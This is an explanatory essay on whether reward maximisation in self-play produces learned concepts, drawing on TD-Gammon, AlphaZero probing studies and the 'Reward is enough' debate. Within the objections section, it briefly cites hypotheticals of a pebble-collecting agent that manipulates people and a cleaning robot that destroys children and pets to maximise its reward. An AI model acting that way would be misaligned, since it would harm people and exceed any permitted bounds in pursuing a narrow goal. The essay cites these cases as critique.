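# Whether reward maximisation in self-play produces intermediate concepts and sub-skills

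## What is claimed and what would count as evidence

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program is not told which actions to take and must find out, by trying them, which bring the most reward, according to NUS News, a publication of the National University of Singapore. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the program practises against current or past copies of itself. Since the 1990s researchers have used self-play to train strong players of backgammon, chess, Go, poker and several video games, often with no reward except the final result. Many of these programs play as if they knew things that the result alone does not contain, for instance that a rook is worth more than a knight, or that betting on a bad hand is sometimes a good move. Researchers disagree about whether the reward produced this apparent knowledge, and about what it would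 mean for a program to have it.

### Learning from a final score

In chess without draws, the program gets a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and nothing until the game is over. The program's policy gives each possible move a probability. Early in training these probabilities are nearly even, so the play is close to random. Its value function predicts the reward still to come from a given position. If the chance of winning from that position is p, the correct prediction is p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1), or 2p − 1. An even position therefore has the value 0, and a position that wins 70% of the time has the value 0.4. In most modern systems a neural network computes both the policy and the value. Such a network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, which training changes slightly after every batch of games.

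A reward based only on the final result can still teach a program which earlier moves are good. The simplest method adds a point to every move of a won game and subtracts a point from every move of a lost one. This is crude for any single game, because winners make bad moves too, but over many games the errors mostly cancel. Suppose a capture wins a piece, and the side making it goes on to win 70% of the time. Over 1,000 games the capture gains about 700 points and loses about 300, for a total of about +400, which luck typically shifts by about 30 either way. An idle pawn move in the same position, after which the game stays even, ends up near zero. Training then makes the capture more probable, although nobody attached a reward to capturing.

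The same pressure acts on the value function. Suppose an extra piece raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, a missing one lowers it to 30%, and a third of all positions are a piece up, a third level and a third a piece down. A value function that ignores the pieces can do no better than predict 0 everywhere, which gives an average squared error of 1. One that computes the piece difference predicts 0.4, 0 or −0.4, which reduces the error to 0.84 in the unequal positions and to about 0.89 overall. The remaining error comes from uncertainty that counting pieces cannot remove. Memorising positions would also reduce the error, but chess has vastly more positions than any training run can visit, and most positions after the opening turn up only once. A piece count also works on new positions. A network that must predict results over millions of positions therefore does better if it computes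 something like the piece difference as an intermediate step.

An intermediate concept is a quantity or pattern, such as the piece difference, that the reward does not specify but the system computes on the way to its output. A sub-skill is behaviour, such as winning a piece, that the reward does not specify but that helps achieve the rewarded outcome. The arithmetic gives a reason to expect both. It shows that good predictions will vary with the piece difference, but not that the network represents that difference as a single quantity. Hundreds of partial patterns, each tied to particular squares, could add up to nearly the same predictions in ordinary positions.

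In self-play the opponent learns too, so the value of an advantage changes during training. An extra piece decides little between two players who move at random, because neither can use it, but it matters more as they improve. The program learns what works against players like itself. But it always has an opponent at its own level, and it needs no record of human games.

Many game programs also use tree search, which tries out sequences of future moves and uses the network to judge where they lead. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 27,000 possible sequences of three moves, so practical programs follow only the promising branches. The program then works backwards from the network's judgements, assuming that each side chooses its best move. A search three moves deep will find a capture three moves away even if nothing in the network corresponds to a threat. In AlphaZero (2017), DeepMind's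 program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, the policy learned from the search's choices, so it is hard to say afterwards whether an ability belongs to the policy or the search.

### The "Reward is enough" hypothesis

In *Reward is enough* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues extended this line of thought from games to intelligence in general. They proposed that every ability people count as part of intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that it helps an agent get more reward for what it does in its surroundings. If so, perception, memory and language would need no separate explanation or training goal.

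The 2021 article's main illustration, reproduced in McGill University's lecture slides *Reward is Enough*, is a squirrel whose only aim is to keep hunger down. To do this, the squirrel presumably needs perception to pick out good nuts, knowledge to understand them, motor control to collect them, planning to decide where to cache them, memory to find them again, and some social intelligence to bluff other animals about where the caches are. The article also claims that viewing an ability as a means to such an aim explains why the ability exists. On this view, an animal tells crocodiles from logs because mistakes can get it eaten, whereas a theory of object recognition on its own describes only what the animal does.

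The slides' example from AI is AlphaGo. Earlier Go research had treated the recognition of good shape, local tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate methods. AlphaGo had the single goal of winning more games, and according to the slides it ended up with a better grasp of all of these, combined in one player. This is weaker evidence for the effect of reward alone than it looks, because the 2016 version of AlphaGo learned to predict human experts' moves before it began self-play.

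The article's title can be read as a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that maximising a reward can produce sub-abilities that nobody specified, and a single clear case would establish it. The strong claim is that this requires nothing else, such as human examples, hand-made inputs or extra rewards for intermediate steps. The strong claim is far harder to test, and the hypothesis as worded does not quite state it. That an ability "can be understood as" serving a reward is a claim about explanation. A squirrel's memory may serve hunger reduction even if evolution built most of it before the squirrel was born. The 2021 article allows for this, since it treats reproductive success as one possible reward signal. The introduction to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, gives a similarly mild summary, that maximising total reward may be enough "to understand intelligence".

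The squirrel argument also has a gap that matters for self-play. It infers what an agent must be able to do if it succeeds in keeping hunger low, but this does not show that a learner starting from nothing will become such an agent. The learner may stop at mediocre performance, or reach a high reward in a way nobody anticipated. In the McGill slides, the lecturer acknowledges this difficulty by listing the efficient maximisation of reward as an open challenge for researchers. The slides do not name the lecturer, though Doina Precup, another of the four authors, is a professor at McGill. The lecturer considers the natural world, and perhaps some simulated worlds, rich enough for reward to suffice, but describes most environments in reinforcement learning research as "definitely NOT rich enough". A note beneath the title suggests a different wording: "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough".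 This wording attributes part of the result to the environment, which in self-play includes the opponents.

### Objections

The best-known reply came from researchers who work on learning with several goals at once. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, a summary of their longer journal article, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) dispute that one number can represent everything an agent needs. An animal, for example, has to balance hunger, thirst, pain and reproduction. The 2021 article had already argued that a single reward can combine several aims by weighting them, but Vamplew and colleagues respond that weighting restricts the solutions an agent can find.

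Suppose that three ways of life score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on food and safety. An agent that cares most about its worst-served need ought to choose the compromise, (4, 4), but no weighted sum will make it do so. With any weights that add up to 1, the compromise scores 4 and the better of the two extremes scores at least 5. A single number computed in another way, such as the lower of the two scores, would favour the compromise, so the example counts against weighted sums more than against single numbers in general. But a designer has to know the right formula beforehand, and Vamplew and colleagues stress that needs change. An agent that keeps its aims separate can learn about goals it may have later while it pursues its present one. They add that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists are more general.

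This objection has little force against self-play in a game with a winner and a loser. The result is one number, and trade-offs between material and king safety matter only through their effect on the chance of winning. The objection has more force against the step from such games to general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues also grant that an agent with a single reward might construct internal reward signals, though they argue that building in several objectives is more practical than hoping the agent finds them. This concession comes close to accepting the weak reading, since such an internal signal would itself be an intermediate concept.

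Vamplew and colleagues also raise a safety concern. The 2021 article imagines an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects and that might, to get more, invent tools, study how pebbles form and persuade people to gather them. This closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, they point out, a thought experiment about an AI system that does enormous harm in pursuit of a trivial goal. If reward alone does produce unplanned skills, some of them will be unwanted.

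*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) disputes the reasoning in the 2021 article. That article argues that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness must acquire perception, memory, language and enough social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot need not acquire these abilities, because it could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, a designer has to add constraints based on human knowledge, and a more capable robot needs more of them. Glukhov allows that the designer can write these constraints into the reward or the environment, but argues that the intelligence then comes from the designer.

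This seems to be the most important objection for games, because people have already written the constraints into the rules. A chess program, for example, cannot win by making an illegal move. Glukhov makes a related point about economic models in which traders with almost no intelligence produce realistic markets. The complex behaviour appears to come from the rules of the exchange, with little contribution from the traders. Anyone who sees a clever manoeuvre in a self-play program has to ask how much of it the rules made inevitable.

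Some of Glukhov's other arguments have held up less well. He considers the hypothesis a narrower version of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by past rewards and punishments and neglected the mind. That may be fair to the hypothesis as a philosophy, but researchers can examine a neural network for the inner states that behaviourists ignored. He also separates optimisation from invention. He thinks an optimiser might learn to send a message several times to guard against errors, but he considers block codes, which add a short mathematical summary that the receiver can use to repair damage, an invention that no agent trained on a single reward could recreate. He offers no test of this. The abstract of a talk by Silver (2025), in *The Era of Experience*, mentions DiscoRL, a system that by his account discovered reinforcement learning algorithms better than any designed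 by humans. Silver is describing his own laboratory's work, but if his description is right, Glukhov drew the line between optimisation and invention in the wrong place.

### What Silver and Sutton have argued since

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) restate the hypothesis cautiously, writing that there is "an argument" that even one reward signal from the environment may suffice for broad intelligence if an agent optimises it well enough. They admit that pursuing a single signal does not look like a way to build an assistant that people can steer. As a remedy, they sketch a reward computed by a neural network from many measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps walked for a user who wants to get fit. The user's feedback would adjust how the network combines these measurements over time. The agent would still maximise one number, but people would have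 a continuing part in deciding what goes into it, which partly addresses the worry about fixed weights. A footnote extends the hypothesis to environments with humans in them and rewards based on human feedback, which makes it easier to defend but harder to test.

Silver and Sutton list the successes of self-play, from backgammon and Go to poker and the video game StarCraft II, but observe that these systems did not cross from closed simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems in the real world. Language models trained on human text are far more general, but they argue that in moving to these models the field lost AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge for itself. Their example of the two strengths combined is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human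 mathematicians and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. Because it started from human proofs, its results cannot show that reward suffices without human data.

In 2026 the strong reading became the basis for a company. Fortune (2026) reported that Silver left DeepMind in January to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* says he considers language models fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge, though some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still expect such models to improve a great deal. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* relays an interview in which he compared human data to a fossil fuel and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. By September the company was valued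 at $5 billion, and Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, described its aim as reaching superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

The clearest statement of the strong reading is *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. It promises a system with "No pre-training. No imitation", which learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". The last phrase weakens the other claims, because someone has to build that world and decide what it teaches. Sutton, who has founded a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, holds a view that is hard to square with this plan. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their "big world hypothesis" as the view that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator,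 and that an agent must go on learning in it for as long as it acts. Sutton and Ineffable Intelligence both want agents that learn from experience, but it is less clear that they agree on whether a constructed world can supply enough of it. The announcements describe plans and give no results that could settle the question.

### Three grades of evidence

The history of self-play can at least test the weak reading, provided that "the program has the concept" means something definite. This claim can be weaker or stronger, depending on whether it means that the concept is readable, used or reusable. A concept is readable if a researcher can decode it from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small model trained to predict the concept from those numbers. A concept is used if changing it inside the network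 changes behaviour. Researchers can test this with activation patching, which replaces part of the network's internal state with the corresponding part from another input. A concept or sub-skill is reusable if it helps on a new task, which a transfer test checks.

A concept can easily be readable from a network's activations without the network using it. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a chess network's activations to count the pieces on the left half of the board. The probe will probably succeed, because the network receives the whole board as input, its early layers still carry the full position, and the count is a simple sum. If the researcher then alters the activations so that the probe's count rises by two, and the network's move and predicted result stay the same, the network was not using the count.

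Showing that a concept is reusable is harder still than showing that it is used. A network might rely on the piece difference in every ordinary game, so that altering its representation of that difference changes the chosen move. It might still learn a chess variant with different starting positions no faster than a network that starts from scratch. In that case, what it computed was tied to the situations it trained on. For sub-skills, reusability is the most important test, because the behaviour can be observed directly and the open question is how far it carries over to new situations.

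### Rival explanations

Evidence that a concept exists does not show where it came from. There are six alternatives to the explanation that it was learned from reward, and more than one can hold in the same case. Three are that designers, search or human data helped produce the concept. These count mainly against the strong reading, since reward may still have contributed. The other three are that the apparent concept is an artefact of measurement, a by-product of optimal play or a shortcut, and these cast doubt on whether there is a concept at all.

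1. The designers supplied it. A program that receives the piece count as an input has not discovered it. Designers may also add shaped reward, which is extra reward for intermediate steps, or build an environment in which each object has one obvious use. The remedy is to take the help away and train again.

2. The search supplied it. A program may seem to understand a threat when it has merely looked three moves ahead. If the ability survives when the network has to choose moves alone, search during play cannot be the explanation, though search during training may have helped to put it there.

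3. Human data supplied it. A language model has read about bluffing before it plays its first hand of poker. Comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning, or with a system that never saw human examples, can separate what the reward added.

4. The measurement created it. A probe with enough capacity can work out the piece difference for itself from a network that merely passes the board along. A researcher who tries a hundred human concepts will also find a few that fit by luck. Running the same probe on an untrained network is a common control.

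5. The game's optimum contains it, so no concept is needed. Good poker includes betting on some weak hands. Any method that approaches optimal play will therefore bluff, even one that merely fills in a table of probabilities and has no representation of what the opponent believes. Here the bluff is a fact about poker, and observing it reveals little about the player.

6. It is a shortcut that matches the concept only in familiar situations. In ordinary games the side with more pieces also tends to control more squares, so a network that measured control would look as if it counted pieces. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to construct positions in which they disagree, such as one where the side with the extra piece has its whole army shut in behind its own pawns.

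## Backgammon: features learned by TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained backgammon networks both with and without hand-made inputs, so the game allows a fairly direct test of whether designers supplied a program's concepts. This work produced his program TD-Gammon in the early 1990s.

In backgammon, two players roll dice to move fifteen checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins. A lone checker is called a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start of its track. Two or more checkers on the same point block the opponent from landing there. A player therefore has to balance racing, blocking and attacking, none of which the final result measures separately.

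### Learning from successive predictions

*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) described a network that took in a board position and predicted White's chance of winning. The program applied the network to the position after each legal move, then played the move with the highest prediction on White's turn and the lowest on Black's. The only reward came at the end of the game, and was 1 if White won and 0 if Black won.

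Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, uses the predictions made during a game as well as its result. Adding a point to every move of a won game would use only the result. Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning in one position and a 60% chance in the next. The later prediction is probably better informed because it is closer to the end of the game, which suggests that the earlier one was too low. The method therefore moves the earlier prediction a fraction of the way towards the later one. With a learning rate of 0.1, it becomes 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.51. At the end of the game, the result replaces the next prediction, so a final position valued at 0.90 rises to 0.91 if White wins.

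This arithmetic is exact for a table with one entry per position. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table, so Tesauro applied the same idea to the network's adjustable numbers, or weights:

Δw = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × (∇Pₜ + λ∇Pₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Pₜ₋₂ + …)

Here Pₜ is the prediction at step t, α is the learning rate, and ∇Pₜ measures how much that prediction would change if each weight changed slightly. λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction also goes to earlier positions. Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7. In the table version of the example, the position one step earlier would rise by 0.007 and the one before that by 0.0049. In a network the amounts differ, and each correction also shifts the predictions for similar positions, since all positions share the same weights. Training therefore repeatedly reinforces a pattern that helps in many positions.

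Tesauro did not expect self-play training to work from random weights, and meant the experiment as a baseline for judging more sensible approaches. Untrained networks played games of several hundred or several thousand moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play, and won about 1% of games against Sun Microsystems' Gammontool program.

### The raw board and the hand-made features

The first networks received only the number of checkers at each location, whose turn it was, and similar facts. They had up to 40 hidden units, each of which computed a weighted sum of the inputs, squashed it into a fixed range and passed the result to the output. The best network, which had 40 hidden units and trained on 200,000 games, won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool. Tesauro estimated that human beginners would win about 40% of games against Gammontool, decent intermediate players 60% and experts 75%.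 The network also matched Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from expert games using hand-made inputs and had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

Tesauro also trained networks with the same inputs on more than 15,000 positions labelled with a human expert's preferences. The best of these won only 59.4% of its games against Gammontool, and it lost 45% to 55% over 10,000 games against the best self-play network. The self-play network was trained without human examples, so they cannot explain its ability.

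These networks had a little help from their designer. The inputs distinguished a single checker on a point (a blot) from two (a safe point). With this encoding, rules such as "blots are bad" need only a suitable weight on each input, as Tesauro (1995) acknowledged in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. The network still had to learn from the results that blots are bad, but it did not have to learn to recognise them.

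For the later versions, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the raw board. These included the chance of a blot being hit and the chance of escaping from behind a barrier, according to *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998). The best of the 1992 networks with features had 80 hidden units and trained on over 300,000 games. It won 73% against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon, and lost 13–18 over 31 games to Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro called the effect of the added features "truly staggering". However, this network also had twice as many hidden units as the best raw-board network and 50% more training games, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the features. The same problem arises with Go programs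 that use hand-made inputs.

Versions from 2.0 onwards also looked ahead. Version 1.0 evaluated only the positions its own moves would produce, whereas a two-ply search also considers the opponent's replies. In Tesauro's account, version 1.0 lost 13 points in 51 games against three leading players, version 2.0 lost 7 points in 38 exhibition games, and version 2.1 lost 1 point in 40 games against Robertie. The encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon* gives 1.5 million training games for version 2.1 and adds that the program lost a 100-game series to the world champion by 8 points in 1998. These matches are short for a game with dice, and the versions also differed in training, so the results do not isolate the effect of look-ahead.

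Search probably explains less of TD-Gammon's strength than it would in chess, because the program could not search deeply. There are 21 distinct rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so every further step multiplies the number of continuations by roughly 400. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) says in its abstract that the network's positional judgement rivals that of human experts without look-ahead, and claims play better than the best humans only for the network combined with a shallow search. Most of the judgement was therefore in the network, though the network had hand-made inputs.

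### What the hidden units computed

The best evidence for learned features comes from the raw-board network with 40 hidden units. Tesauro plotted the input weights of two of these units as a grid of black and white squares and found patterns that an experienced player could recognise.

One unit had negative weights for Black's checkers, which grew steadily with the checkers' position along the track. It also had a positive weight for checkers Black had already taken off and a negative one for White's. Together these weights approximate how far Black still has to go, and Tesauro interpreted the unit as an estimate of Black's lead in the race. The other unit had strong positive weights for points that Black held in his home board, for White checkers waiting to re-enter after a hit, and for White blots. It had negative weights for points that White held in Black's home board. All of these affect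 whether Black can attack successfully. Nobody had told the network about racing or attacking, or rewarded it for either.

On the three-grade scale, this is slightly more than readable, because these weights help produce the prediction and changing either unit would change it. Tesauro did not test whether the attacking unit was responsible for good attacking moves, for example by switching it off. He also showed only two of the forty units, so it is unclear how many of the others made sense to him. The racing unit shows that a recognisable feature does not guarantee skill, because the same networks played the late, racing part of the game rather badly.

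Tesauro reported that during the first few thousand games, the networks learned to hit the opponent, avoid leaving blots and build new points. A linear evaluation, which assigns a fixed value to each arrangement at each location and adds up the values, can express all of this. The networks learned more sophisticated concepts after tens of thousands of games. His example is the player's own 7 point, which is useful early on as a block and a landing place but becomes a liability once the other checkers are home. No fixed value is right in both situations, so to value the 7 point correctly, a network has to combine information about it with information about the rest of the board. This context-dependent judgment is a better candidate for an intermediate concept than "blots are bad".

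### The openings that experts changed

TD-Gammon also changed how people played. For about thirty years, experts with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This move, called slotting, risks a hit for a chance to build a strong point quickly. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favoured splitting the two rearmost checkers instead, moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. A few top players tried it, some had notable tournament successes, and by 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

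The analysis was a rollout, in which the program plays out each candidate position thousands of times with different dice and compares the results. A rollout counts actual wins and losses instead of just repeating the network's prediction, but TD-Gammon plays both sides, and both might make the same mistakes. The success of human players who adopted the split is therefore useful independent evidence. The published analysis came from a version with hand-made features, but Tesauro had already noticed the same preference for splitting in networks given only the raw board, so the features did not create it. Human games are also very unlikely to be the source, since the experts were slotting.

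### Pollack and Blair's challenge

In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, an earlier conference paper, Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University pointed out that temporal-difference learning had not led to similar breakthroughs elsewhere, even in other games. They suspected that much of TD-Gammon's success was due to backgammon itself rather than the learning method, and tested this by replacing Tesauro's method with one of the simplest available.

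Pollack and Blair used nearly the same raw-board inputs in a network with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all initially zero. In each generation, they added random noise to a copy of the current champion and played it against the original for a few games. If the copy won clearly enough, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. They used no gradients or predictions of the result. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences, and their best player won about 45%. They considered this about the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks, though nobody had yet tested those against Pubeval.

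Their explanation was that both players in backgammon usually still have a chance of winning. They took positions from games the champion played against itself and played each one out with 200 different dice sequences. As long as the two sides were still in contact, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%. Almost every move could therefore still affect the result, whereas in many other tasks an early blunder leaves nothing to learn from. The dice also stop two copies of a program from settling into one narrow kind of game. Self-play contributed as well, since in a variant of the experiment, networks that trained against a fixed opponent did worse than those that trained against the current champion.

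Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*. He tested his old networks against Pubeval over 10,000 games each and repeated the hill-climbing experiment with a slightly different kind of noise.

| Training method | Hidden units | Wins against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing, Pollack and Blair | 20 | 40%, at best about 45% |
| Hill-climbing, repeated by Tesauro | 20 | at best 41% |
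| Temporal-difference learning | 10 | 50.7% |
| Temporal-difference learning | 20 | 55.7% |
| Temporal-difference learning | 40 | 60.2% |

When both networks have 20 hidden units, the gap is 11 to 16 percentage points. Tesauro estimated that this gap equals 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

Tesauro also proposed an explanation, that the network had probably learned nothing beyond a linear evaluation. He inferred this partly from its failure to equal Pubeval, which consists of two linear evaluations, one for general play and one for the race. This inference is weak, because a nonlinear player can also be bad. His better evidence is that the weights were still very small when his repeated hill-climbing run stopped improving. The squashing curve is almost straight near its middle, so hidden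 units with small weights in effect just add up their inputs, and the whole network amounts to a single weighted sum, which is a linear evaluation. Tesauro called this a working hypothesis and did not know whether longer training would have changed it.

### What the exchange settles

Pollack and Blair were wrong about the level their networks had reached, but much of their argument still holds. Hill-climbing, a very crude method guided only by who won, produced a fair player, so fair play in backgammon is poor evidence of learned context-dependent concepts. Tesauro had himself argued in 1995 that the dice help learning by forcing the network to explore and by making the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. Glukhov's objection that people may credit the learner for what the environment contributes is strong here. The result does not count against reward, though,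 because hill-climbing also selects for winning.

The case for learned features rests on the playing strength beyond that level. Tesauro's networks improved as he added hidden units, as expected if they used the extra units to represent combinations that a linear evaluation misses. But the larger networks also trained on more games, and his 1998 comparison omits the networks without hidden units that he trained in 1992, which would have shown directly what hidden units add. A higher win rate also doesn't show whether the useful combinations correspond to anything a player would call racing or attacking.

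Later researchers have mostly approached the question by measuring playing strength. Boyan, whom Pollack and Blair cite for replicating Tesauro's result, divided the work among several networks to learn strategies that depend on context, and his best program came second at the 1992 Computer Games Olympiad. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* mentions at least two other neural network programs that appear to play better than any human, so the success did not depend on something peculiar to Tesauro's program. In *GP-Gammon* (2005), researchers evolved small computer programs instead of training networks, and the best won 58% of its games against Pubeval, a result between those of Tesauro's networks with 20 and 40 hidden units. They built these programs partly from backgammon features chosen by hand, so two players can have nearly the same win rate even when their concepts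 come from quite different sources.

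## Chess: human and non-human concepts in AlphaZero

Tesauro could look for concepts in a backgammon network by plotting the weights of single units. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each, too many to inspect one at a time, so researchers search it with statistical tools. These tools can detect a concept that the network does not compute. Chess is a good place to test whether reward maximisation in self-play produces concepts, because two rival explanations are weak here. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules and the positions of the pieces but no piece values, and it did not learn from human games.

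### The training loop

The network's input is a stack of 8 × 8 grids. Twelve mark the squares of each side's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and others record information such as castling rights. The input also includes the piece grids for the seven preceding positions. The network computes a policy, which assigns a probability p(a) to each move *a*, and a value v, between −1 and +1, of the position for the side to move.

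Training starts from random weights. Before each move of a self-play game, the tree search runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves that have a high probability under the policy or have led to good values so far, and then applies the network to the position at the end of the line. The search's probability for each move, π(a), is that move's share of the visits. It is usually a better guide than p(a), because the search has examined where the moves lead. The program picks its move according to π. After the game, it stores each position with its π and the game's result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.

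The store holds the latest million positions. At each training step the program draws 4,096 of them and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Every 1,000 steps the updated network takes over the self-play games.

The first term moves the predicted value towards the game's result, and the second moves the policy towards π, the search's visit proportions. Suppose only two moves matter, and the policy gives a bishop sacrifice a probability of 0.2 and a quiet move 0.8. If the search makes 600 of its 800 visits to the sacrifice, π is 0.75 for the sacrifice and 0.25 for the quiet move. The second term, using natural logarithms, is then 1.26. It falls as the policy approaches π and reaches its minimum, 0.56, when they match. In similar positions later, the search starts from a better policy and can use its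 visits to explore deeper lines.

The reward enters this loop only through z. If a kind of attack tends to lose, the losses first lower the values of positions where it has begun. The search then visits the attacking moves less often, and the policy learns to give them a lower probability. AlphaZero therefore cannot show what the reward would have produced without a search. In 80% of the self-play games, a side resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less, so z depended partly on the network's own prediction.

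### Probing for human concepts

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved the network at intervals so they could examine it at every stage. The team, which included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, "having the bishop pair" is a function that gives 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

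McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation function by hand. The function adds up separate scores for material, mobility (how freely the pieces can move), king safety, threats, passed pawns, space and other features. McGrath and colleagues also wrote 116 functions of their own for more specific patterns, such as forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

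They then took positions from 100,000 human games, computed the value of every concept in each position, and recorded the network's activations for the same positions. For every concept, at every layer and at many stages of training, they trained a separate linear probe. Such a probe multiplies each activation h by a weight and adds up the results:

g = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄h₁₆₃₈₄ + b

For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns this sum into a probability. Training adjusted only the probe's weights, not the network's, to minimise the squared error on up to 100,000 positions plus a penalty on the total size of the probe's weights. The penalty drives most of these weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer to predict the concept.

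McGrath and colleagues scored the probes on 30,000 other positions. For numerical concepts they used r², which compares the probe's errors with those of a constant guess at the average:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

If the true scores in three positions are −2, 0 and 2 and the probe predicts −1, 0 and 1, its squared errors add up to 2. The true scores' squared deviations from their average of 0 add up to 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy similarly, so that guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

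### How a measurement can create a concept

A network computes everything from its input, so it cannot add information about the position. For example, the placement of the pieces already determines whether a bishop can take the queen. A probe's success can still be informative, because the network can change how easily a simple method extracts this information. McGrath and colleagues draw an analogy with an image, which contains the same information after encryption but is much harder to understand.

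A weighted sum of piece positions cannot express exactly whether a bishop attacks the queen, because this depends on whether the two share a diagonal and whether any piece stands between them. If a weighted sum of the activations in, for example, layer 8 does express it, the first eight layers must have done the nonlinear part of the computation. A probe more powerful than a weighted sum would not support this conclusion, because the probe itself could compute the bishop's moves.

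Two controls in the 2021 work guard against this. The first trains the same kind of probe on the raw input, where any success is due to the board and the probe rather than the network. The second replaces the concept with a random number for each position. A probe that combines more than 16,000 activations might be able to fit almost anything, in which case it would also succeed on the random numbers. In the journal version, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) report that probes for random labels scored zero everywhere. They also use the untrained network as a baseline, since even random weights combine the inputs in new ways, some of which could help a linear probe. Many concepts scored low on the raw input and in the untrained network but much higher later, so neither the board nor the probe can account for the increase.

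Results can still depend heavily on the probe, as one finding about material shows. The difference in piece counts is an exact weighted sum of the input, in which each of one's own pieces adds one and each of the opponent's subtracts one, so an unrestricted probe would find it in the raw board. The probes in this study could read it only after AlphaZero had been trained, and they read it better in deeper layers. The reason seems to be the penalty on the probes' weights, since an exact count needs a weight for every square where a piece might stand. The same probes could read each side's own count from the raw board, presumably because both sides lose pieces as a game goes on and a rough count captures most of that variation. The difference between the counts is smaller, so reading it takes more precision.

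The probe's failure on the raw board is therefore partly an effect of the measurement, but its success in deeper layers is still informative. McGrath and colleagues conclude that later layers encode the difference compactly enough to be read with a few weights. Training thus appears to have produced something closer to a single quantity than to many scattered patterns.

### What the probes found

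Early in training, the probes could recover almost nothing of Stockfish's total score. Their accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers of the network. For many other concepts, accuracy started to rise at around 32,000 steps. Within the trained network, accuracy typically increased over the first ten layers and then stayed level, which suggests that the later layers select moves or compute features outside the researchers' list. A second training run from different random weights gave very similar results.

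The figure for the total score is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it looks. Two competent methods of judging who is winning will agree in most positions, even if they work differently. A probe should therefore recover much of Stockfish's total from any network that predicts results well, even if the network never computes king safety or mobility as Stockfish does.

The probe's largest errors fit this interpretation. In 12 of the worst cases, the probe rated the position much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search follows an exchange to its end, so its evaluation can ignore unfinished ones. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to account for them. The probe had found something that resembled Stockfish's score but differed from it for an understandable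 reason. McGrath and colleagues say this was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they examined in this way, so they had not searched for a striking example.

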